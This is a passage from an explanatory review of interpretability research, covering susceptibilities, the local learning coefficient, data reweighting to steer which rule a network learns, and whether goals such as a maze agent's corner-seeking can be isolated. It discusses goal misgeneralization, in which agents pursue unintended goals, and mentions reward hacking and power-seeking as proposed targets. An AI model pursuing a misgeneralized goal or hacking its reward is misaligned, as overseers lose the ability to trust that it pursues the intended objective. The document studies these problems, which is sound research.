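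To find the groups, Gordon and colleagues removed the response common to all heads, linked each token to its nearest neighbours, and searched for sets with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a set's links that leave it. They found 510 clusters. In a random sample of 30, most had a single theme that covered more than 90% of their members.

The clusters depend on a token's function as well as its identity. An asterisk used for multiplication falls in different clusters from an asterisk that marks italics, and "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject.

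Gordon and colleagues checked the clusters against features from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They counted a match if a feature was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. The features came from the larger Pythia-70M because none were available for Pythia-14M, and they warn against reading too much into the rate. A token can have several active features but belongs to at most one cluster.

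They also recomputed the links using susceptibilities from other Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights. The original clusters still had conductance well below 1, while random sets of tokens had values near 1, so the larger models respond to many of the same patterns. But when they searched for clusters directly in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models presumably learn more patterns, so the method seems to lose detail as models grow, perhaps because sampling gets harder.

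These clusters concern punctuation, grammar, mathematics and code. A goal that slightly influences many predictions might not appear as a cluster.

### Predicting which data will teach a skill

Susceptibilities can also support predictions about training. Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer with 15 million weights to generate 16-by-16 grids of varying density, in which a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. They measured a susceptibility that counted the loss only at sites that had to be occupied for the path to exist. It was positive at every density and larger at lower ones. The researchers took this to mean that sparse grids are better for teaching the model to form a path.

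They then retrained the model on different mixtures. With a larger share of sparse grids it learned to form paths faster, and with a larger share of dense grids it learned more slowly. The overall susceptibility, which counted every site, would not have predicted this. It changed sign near the average density of the training data and mainly reflected how well the model fitted each density. A useful prediction required knowing which sites mattered for the skill.

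### Choosing data to change the network

Susceptibilities predict how a change in the training data alters the network. *Patterning*, by George Wang and Daniel Murfet, reverses the calculation, starting from a desired change in the network and solving for the change in the data predicted to produce it. Let $d\mu$ be a small change in the measured quantities, one for each component, and $dh$ a small change in the weight given to each training example. Then $d\mu=\chi\,dh$, where $\chi$ is the table of susceptibilities.

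1. Measure how each component responds to each example.
2. Choose a target change, $d\mu_{\text{target}}$.
3. Compute the smallest reweighting that produces it, $dh=\chi^{\dagger}d\mu_{\text{target}}$, where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse for tables that aren't square.
4. Train a new network on the reweighted data.

If no combination of examples moves the components in the desired direction, reweighting the examples cannot reach the target. The equation is also linear, so it is accurate only for small changes.

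Wang and Murfet first tried to strengthen or weaken the induction circuit in the model with 3 million parameters. The second component of the response matrix already linked this circuit to repeated sequences, so according to the equation, they needed to give the tokens in those sequences more or less weight. They multiplied the weight of the most strongly linked tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four networks in each condition.

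With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and copied repeated sequences more strongly. The unmodified networks usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. As a side effect, removing the tokens altered the responses to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets. Among the networks compared on ordinary text, one per condition, the unmodified network had the lowest loss and the one without repeated sequences had the highest.

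The result confirms that the method can find data that control a circuit. The case is fairly easy, though, since training does little to teach a model to copy repeated sequences if predicting them doesn't reduce the loss. A simple search for repeated text might have worked as well, but the study doesn't compare the two. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

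### Two rules for balancing brackets

The second experiment is closer to a choice between goals. In a task from Li and colleagues, a small transformer reads up to 40 round brackets and decides whether they are correctly nested. Every incorrect sequence in the training data has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network can get every training example right with either of two rules, Nested, which checks that each bracket closes properly, or Equal-Count, which only compares the totals. The rules disagree on sequences such as "))((", which are absent from training. Accuracy on these held-out sequences is near 1 for a network that uses Nested and near 0 for one that uses Equal-Count.

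Wang and Murfet wanted to control which rule a new network would learn. If both rules fit the training data equally well, a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower LLC, so they looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one rule relative to the other. They used whole-model susceptibilities, with no weight refinement. Writing $\chi^{N}$ and $\chi^{EQ}$ for the susceptibilities at the two solutions, the equation for favouring Nested gives

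$$dh\propto(a+b)\,\chi^{EQ}-(b+c)\,\chi^{N},$$

where $a$ and $c$ are the sums of squares of $\chi^{N}$ and $\chi^{EQ}$, and $b$ is the sum of their products. When $a=c$, this is proportional to the gap $\chi^{EQ}-\chi^{N}$, so examples with a large positive gap should get more weight.

The researchers estimated the gaps on 1,024 training sequences in 30 trained networks, then averaged over the three networks with the highest held-out accuracy and the three with the lowest. Two kinds of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. In "almost equal" sequences, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, and closing brackets are ahead at least as often as opening ones along the sequence. Both rules reject both kinds, so adding them to the training data gives the network no evidence for one rule over the other.

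Wang and Murfet generated thousands of each kind and used them to replace some of the incorrect sequences in the original set of 200,000. They estimated the LLCs of 15 existing networks on each dataset, then trained 100 new networks on each, using 10 random seeds and 10 orderings of the data.

| Training data | Estimated LLCs compared with the original data | Mean held-out accuracy of new networks |
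|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Higher for Nested, nearly unchanged for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Lower for both, especially for Nested | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, as predicted. The "almost equal" sequences moved the average towards Nested, also as intended, but many networks still didn't learn it. (A mean of 0.497 doesn't mean that 49.7% of the networks used Nested, since some had intermediate accuracy.)

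### Did the LLC cause the change?

The "almost equal" data were meant to work by raising the LLC of Equal-Count, but they worked by lowering the LLC of Nested instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation. About 3.7% of randomly generated sequences are of this kind, but they made up around 70% of the incorrect examples in the new dataset. The choice of loss may also have contributed, because the susceptibilities used the loss on the original data, while the later estimates used the loss on the new data. As the one-weight example shows, the two measurements can move in opposite directions.

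The theory has a further difficulty. The original data already contained "almost nested" and "almost equal" sequences, and changing how often an example occurs doesn't change the exact LLC of a network that does as well as possible on every input. If these networks come close to that condition, the estimates change because they are measured at a finite tolerance. Training also uses a finite amount of data, so the geometry at finite tolerance could still determine which rule a network learns, but the exact LLC can't be the explanation.

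The result could also have a more ordinary explanation. Early in training, a network has only a rough version of either rule. A rough version of Nested may fail on sequences that are correct until the last two brackets, so adding many such sequences could steer training towards Equal-Count before either solution has formed. The control was the original dataset. A stronger control would have replaced the same number of sequences with near misses chosen some other way, to test whether using susceptibilities to choose sequences works better than a reasonable guess.

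### How close this comes to choosing a goal

The bracket task, like the mouse's choice between the corner and the cheese, has two solutions that agree on the training data but disagree on conflict data. Networks trained on the same examples can learn either one. Researchers changed which solution a network learned without showing it any conflict data. This matters because designers can't always anticipate the situations in which a good goal and a bad one would lead to different behavior.

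But the researchers themselves relied on conflict data. They knew both rules in advance, and they had to use the held-out sequences to identify networks that had learned each one before they could measure the two solutions separately. To do the same for an advanced system, designers would need a trained copy with the intended goal, another with the unintended goal, and a reliable way to tell them apart, in which case they could already deploy the copy with the intended goal.

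The rules also require different computations, because Nested has to track the order of the brackets and Equal-Count doesn't. The experiment therefore changed which algorithm the network learned, without separating a goal from the skill needed to pursue it. Wang and Murfet propose future applications to reward hacking, power-seeking and goal misgeneralization, where the method would raise the complexity of heading for the corner. They have not tested any of these applications.

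### Why data might shape what a network becomes

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) set out the wider argument behind this work in *You Are What You Eat*. The main methods for aligning language models, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or on human preferences, work by changing the training data. The data determine the geometry of the loss, which guides training, and training produces the internal structure that governs behaviour in new situations. Developers control the data and observe some of the resulting behaviour. Two networks can pass the same tests with different internal algorithms, so Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that testing alone can't provide assurance and that alignment needs a science of the steps between data and behaviour.

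They also argue that even perfect training data may not be enough, because a Bayesian learner with too few examples can prefer a simple, misaligned solution to the more accurate one the designers intended. They acknowledge that networks trained by SGD may not share this preference. They also consider the opposing views that alignment doesn't require this understanding and that such understanding is unattainable.

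The induction experiment supports the claim that data shape internal structure, since changing the weight of some tokens determined whether a known circuit formed. The bracket experiment tests more of the chain, because changing the data altered the estimated geometry and shifted which rule the networks learned in the direction the geometry predicted. It can't show that the geometry caused the shift, because the change in the data could have affected training in another way. It also inferred the new networks' rules from their answers and didn't examine their internal structure. Those answers give some support to people who favour testing, since a simple test identified the rule once someone knew what to test.

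Neither experiment tests the claim about perfect data. Both bracket rules classify every training example correctly, so the simpler rule was never the less accurate one. The closest evidence still comes from Carroll and colleagues, whose transformers approached a simpler, less accurate solution and then moved to a more complex one.

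## Could a refined coefficient isolate the computation that serves a goal?

The best argument that a refined coefficient could isolate a goal relies on subtracting one estimate from another. A mouse that seeks the corner and a mouse that seeks the cheese make the same moves when the cheese is in the corner, and often make different moves when it is elsewhere. Either way, the mouse has to see the walls and plan a route. A researcher could therefore estimate the coefficient on agreement data, where both goals lead to the same action, and estimate it again after adding conflict data, where they lead to different actions. Subtracting the first estimate from the second should cancel the contribution of skills that the mouse already needs on the agreement data, leaving the complexity of pursuing its particular goal. Restricting the measurement to the parts of the network that seem to carry the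 goal would remove more of the unrelated computation.

The subtraction works perfectly in the two-weight model of the mouse, where $a$ is the weight on the direction of the corner and $b$ is the weight on the direction of the cheese. For a corner-seeker scored against its own outputs, the coefficient is 1/2 on agreement data, where only $a+b$ matters, and 1 once conflict data are included. The difference of 1/2 comes from a single direction in weight space, along which $a$ falls as $b$ rises. Moving in that direction turns the corner-seeker into a cheese-seeker.

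Measuring the coefficient on the agreement and conflict data together is safer than measuring it on the conflict data alone. When a network is scored against its own outputs, adding inputs can never lower the exact coefficient, so subtracting the agreement-only value from the combined value can't give a negative result. The conflict data alone could give a lower value than the agreement data if the mouse used some computation only when the goals agreed.

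Anyone who has data on which the goals conflict can learn which goal the mouse has by watching where it goes. The coefficient would therefore be useful only for comparing how complex the goals are.

### One gate and two maps

Whether the remainder is the cost of the goal depends on what counts as part of the goal. Consider a network with two maps, each of which turns a view of the maze into a move towards a target. Map A leads to the corner and has 10 weights. Map B leads to the cheese and has 40, because it also has to recognise cheese. One more weight, the gate $g$, chooses between them:

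$$f(x)=(1-g)\,A(x)+g\,B(x).$$

The mouse heads for the corner at $g=0$ and for the cheese at $g=1$. If the gate and each weight in the active map change the moves independently, each contributes 1/2 to the coefficient.

At $g=0$, the gate and the ten weights of map A affect the moves. Small changes to map B have no effect, because the network multiplies map B's output by zero. There are therefore 11 constrained directions, and the coefficient is 5.5. At $g=1$, there are 41 constrained directions, and the coefficient is 20.5. The gate alone has a coefficient of 1/2 in both cases.

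On agreement data, both maps give the same moves. Suppose that eight weights in each map matter on this data, and that both sets of weights can change the moves in the same eight ways. Then turning the gate makes no difference, and the coefficient is 4 for both mice.

| Weights that vary | Data and outputs scored | Follows A | Follows B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All data, moves only | 5.5 | 20.5 |
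| All | Agreement data, moves only | 4 | 4 |
| Gate only | All data, moves only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All | All data, moves and the outputs of both maps | 25.5 | 25.5 |

Subtracting the agreement value leaves 1.5 for the corner and 16.5 for the cheese. This cancels the shared skill, but a gap of 15 remains, all of it due to map B's larger size.

If a goal is only the choice of a target, the gate is the whole goal and the two goals are equally complex. If a goal also includes the means of recognising and locating its target, the cheese goal is more complex by 15. Both definitions are reasonable, but the first counts only what a network must add to what it already represents, while the second counts everything the behaviour requires.

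A researcher can make the choice explicit through the loss, as in the last row of the table. If the loss also scores what each map computes, it constrains all 50 map weights whichever map is in use, and the coefficient is 25.5 for both mice. The cheese detector counts as part of the goal if the loss scores only the moves, and as part of perception if the loss also scores the detector's output.

Neither reading gives the quantity that matters in the simplicity argument. If the training data contain no conflict, a Bayesian learner compares 4 with 4, because training does not constrain the other 32 weights of map B and they add no penalty. A higher coefficient on conflict data would therefore not explain why training produced a corner-seeker. But a real cheese-seeker might need more weights even on agreement data, if it could reach the corner only by recognising the cheese there. Elliott and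 colleagues' corner-only estimates were too noisy to settle this.

### Recognising the target

An estimate on conflict data covers everything the network uses on those inputs, including perception. Subtracting the estimate on data where the goals agree removes the cheese detector's contribution only if the mouse also uses the detector on that data. An agent with an unintended goal may not have a cheese detector at all.

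In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied a CoinRun agent that ran to the far right of each level instead of seeking the coin. They trained two helper policies to decide when the agent should hand over to an expert. The helper that saw the game screen asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and in none when it was absent. The helper that saw only the agent's internal state asked for help in 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and seemed to respond to ledges instead.

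Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. Their evidence is indirect, since they inferred this from the helper's behaviour and used only the agent's penultimate layer. An earlier layer might detect the coin and a later one discard the information. But if Trinh and colleagues are right, a coin-seeker and a wall-seeker differ in perception as well as in goals, and no choice of data could subtract a detector that only one of them has.

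The best reply is to train both agents to perceive the same things. Each mouse's network could have a second output for the position of the cheese, and training could reward accuracy on this output whatever the mouse's goal. If the coefficient were measured on this output as well as the moves, the cheese detector would add the same amount to both mice's coefficients. This works only for the kinds of perception that a researcher thinks of in advance.

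### Weights with no single owner

The example assumes that the maps have separate weights, which simplifies the arithmetic but is unlikely. Suppose instead that map B reuses all ten of map A's weights and adds 30 of its own. The totals stay at 5.5 and 20.5. If the shared weights count in full toward both goals, the cheese goal is about 3.7 times as complex as the corner goal. If they count toward neither, the totals fall to 0.5 and 15.5, and the ratio rises to 31.

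The difference between the goals is 15 under both rules, so a researcher could report differences and avoid ratios or shares. This works here because the parts simply add up, but the refined coefficients of a network's parts generally don't.

A low value is also ambiguous. In the mouse that follows map A, the 40 weights of map B have a joint coefficient of 0, as they would if they were random numbers. The whole-network value of 5.5 does not show that changing one weight would make the mouse follow a complete second map to the cheese. The coefficient is the same for an unused mechanism as for a missing one, and it can be similar for a simple or redundant one. A researcher can distinguish these cases by intervening. Turning the gate would send the mouse to the cheese if map B worked and make it wander if map B were noise.

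### Choosing the parts without assuming the answer

If a researcher chooses which weights to measure because they seem to serve the goal, the result depends on a judgement that the measurement was supposed to inform. The researcher can address this by choosing the weights with a separate method, such as interventions on one set of mazes, and then measuring the coefficient on another set.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, by Ulisse Mini and colleagues, is the most relevant early work. They studied a version of Langosco and colleagues' maze network trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5-by-5 region. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose active area followed the cheese.

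They tested these channels by replacing their activations with ones recorded in a different maze. At the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate, the mouse's most likely move changed in 11% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in the same place, and in 40% when the cheese was somewhere else. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely through the position of the cheese, but not entirely, since the first figure would otherwise be close to zero.

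A second test covered every open square in 30 mazes and gave weaker results. Replacing the activations changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese position was random and 0.88% when it was the same. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the effect was somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese's position. Averaging over all squares may understate the effect, because the mouse faces a real choice on only a few of them.

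They could also redirect the mouse. Raising one activation out of 32,768 often sent it towards the matching part of the maze, though this didn't work for every location. To measure success, they averaged the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to each target square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

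Some of these interventions probably act on perception. Mini and colleagues recorded how the activations changed when cheese was present and then subtracted that change, which made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese. But in most of the mazes they examined, this had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a mouse that can't see cheese may still want it. A similar vector for the top right corner is a better candidate for part of the goal. Adding it drew the mouse further into the corner, and they suggest that it raises the priority of going there. Subtracting it did not have the opposite effect, which they did not expect.

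These results are a starting point, but they concern activations, and the coefficient applies to weights. The obvious choice of weights is the set of filters that write to the 11 channels. The channels overlap in function, and redundant parts can each have a coefficient near zero when measured alone, so a researcher should measure those filters together.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, to recover an agent's position, the location of its goal and its planned sequence of actions. A probe can find information that the agent never uses, so researchers would still need to intervene on any part of the network found this way to test whether the agent uses it.

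*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such interventions in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers added the agent's own representations of directions at some squares and a representation meaning "never" at others, then used a probe to compare its plans with and without the edits. This is evidence about how the agent represents a route. The parts of a network that represent a route need not be the ones that represent its goal, since a mouse can take a new route to the same cheese.

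### Building the goal into a known place

Researchers can also avoid the search by deciding during training where each behaviour will go. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) do this in *Gradient Routing* by applying a mask to each training example that controls which parts of the network the example can update. The mask affects only learning, not how the network computes its output. They trained an agent to visit two kinds of square, DIAMOND and GHOST, confining each behaviour to its own module. Removing the GHOST module steered the agent towards DIAMOND squares. The method worked even when only 1% of the training data had labels.

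In such an agent, a researcher would know which weights to measure before estimating anything. But the modules may contain more than goals. Cloud and colleagues found that a routed region also picks up related material, which they call absorption. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the network's internal activity, and that dimension also became associated with words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

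Absorption helps remove a dangerous capability when the labels are incomplete, but it is a drawback when measuring a goal. A module trained on trips to the cheese could absorb the cheese detector and any route planning that the mouse uses mainly on those trips, so the module's coefficient would still combine the complexity of the goal with that of the skills.

The California model also contains a simple switch that controls something complex, much like the gate. Adding a single number to the routed dimension makes the model write about California, and that writing draws on knowledge stored across the network.

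### Goals that are not separate parts

The most basic objection is that there may be no distinct computation to isolate. Mini and colleagues describe the goals of their maze network as redundant, distributed and dependent on context. Using three distances in each maze, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One of these, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, seemed to matter even after they accounted for the number of steps. A planner seeking the cheese would have little reason to use straight-line distance in a maze. The mouse behaves more as if seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit.

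An agent may also pursue a goal in some situations but not others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested individual trained agents with the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze. Agents trained with more conflict data, or with better methods of selecting mazes, reached the cheese in a larger share of these positions. The agents in between sought it in only some positions, and it is unclear what "the goal" of such an agent would be.

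Failure would still be informative. If no part of the network responded to a change of goal more than a random set of weights did, that would be some evidence against the idea that a goal is a part one could swap out. The evidence would be weak on its own, because an insensitive estimator would give the same result. Researchers should therefore first try the procedure on a network built like the gate example, where the answers are known.

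### A proposed experiment

The cheese gridworld could put these arguments to the test. The design below is a proposal, not work that anyone has reported.

The first step is to restore the inner walls that Elliott and colleagues removed, using layouts without loops. Every pair of squares then has exactly one shortest path, so until the mouse reaches either target, each goal has exactly one best move and every position is clearly an agreement or a conflict. In the open grid, by contrast, the best moves for the two goals overlap only partly in 7,150 of the 14,400 arrangements of mouse and cheese with the mouse outside the corner.

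Classifying positions is also stricter than classifying whole mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a maze as distinguishing the goals if at least one of the best routes to the corner misses the cheese, but a particular corner-seeker might take another route that passes over the cheese.

The agents' goals and skills should vary independently, because an agent can fail to reach a target either because it lacks the ability or because it has a different goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* raises this problem for behavioural tests in general.

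1. Train 20 parent networks to reach a marked square anywhere in a maze and to report where the cheese is. Ten see only small mazes, and ten see mazes of every size.
2. Make three copies of each parent. Reward one for reaching the cheese, one for reaching the top left corner and one for reaching the top right corner. Place the cheese at random for all three, and keep training their reports of its position.
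3. Stop training each copy when it gives the correct move an average probability of 0.95 in small mazes. Otherwise, differences in confidence or training time could look like differences in complexity.

This gives 60 agents whose goals are known. The two corners are mirror images, so the two corner goals should be almost equally complex. Any large difference between their coefficients would indicate a fault in the method.

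For each layer $V$, the researcher then computes

$$D(V)=\hat\lambda(V;\text{agreement and conflict})-\hat\lambda(V;\text{agreement}),$$

using a fixed list of positions from small mazes that all the agents can solve. The loss is the KL divergence from the agent's own outputs. For the first term, it is better to add the losses on the two kinds of position than to average them, because an average would halve the influence of the agreement positions. The goal effect is the mean of $D(V)$ for the cheese-seekers minus the mean for those that seek the top left corner. The skill effect is the mean for agents trained on every size of maze minus the mean for those trained on small ones.

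Each estimate needs two versions, one that scores only the moves and one that also scores the reported position of the cheese. Based on the gate example, the goal effect should be larger in the first version. Random sets of weights, each the same size as the layer under test, provide a baseline. The researcher should also repeat the estimates at several temperatures and localization strengths, because the estimator can misrank components at a single setting.

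The shared parents make a direct intervention possible. Researchers could copy one layer from a cheese-seeker into the corner-seeker that came from the same parent, then test the mouse in mazes not used in the measurements. If that layer carries the goal, the mouse should now go to the cheese and still navigate the maze. Copying random sets of weights of the same size would show how much of any change comes simply from disturbing the network.

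The main obstacle is computing time. The original network has 18 layers, so 60 agents and two sets of data require 2,160 estimates at a single setting, not counting the second version and the random controls. At the five hours per checkpoint that Elliott and colleagues needed, this would take 10,800 hours on one graphics processor. A fixed list of positions should be much faster, since the sampler would not have to play out whole episodes. It also keeps the situations that the loss covers the same when the weights change. Even so, a sensible pilot would use a few layers and perhaps four parents.

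### Results for and against

The researcher should settle the size of effect that counts as a success before looking at the results.

| Comparison | Evidence for isolating a goal | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and random sets of weights | A few layers have a much larger goal effect than the random sets | Random sets have an equally large effect |
| Goal and skill | The same layers have little skill effect | Their skill effect is as large as their goal effect |
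| Top left and top right corners | The values are nearly equal | They differ as much as the corner and the cheese |
| Sampler settings and parents | The order of the goals is the same in nearly every case | The order depends on the temperature or the parent |
| Copying a layer | The mouse changes its target and still takes a shortest path | The mouse gets lost or keeps its old target |

The cheese would probably have a higher coefficient than the corner when only the moves count, mainly in layers that detect the cheese and pass on its position. Most of that gap would probably disappear once the reports also counted. The coefficient would then have measured the complexity of using a target representation, with little left to attribute to the choice of target. People who include recognition in the goal could call this a success, but it would not support the idea of a small, separable goal whose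 complexity can be measured directly.

Even a clear success would come from an easy case, because copies of one parent share their skills and may differ only in something like a gate. The question was motivated by a harder case, an agent trained from scratch with the cheese always in the corner. Reward never shaped this agent's behaviour on conflict positions, so its moves there may be hesitant or inconsistent, and scoring it against its own outputs would treat that noise as part of the goal.
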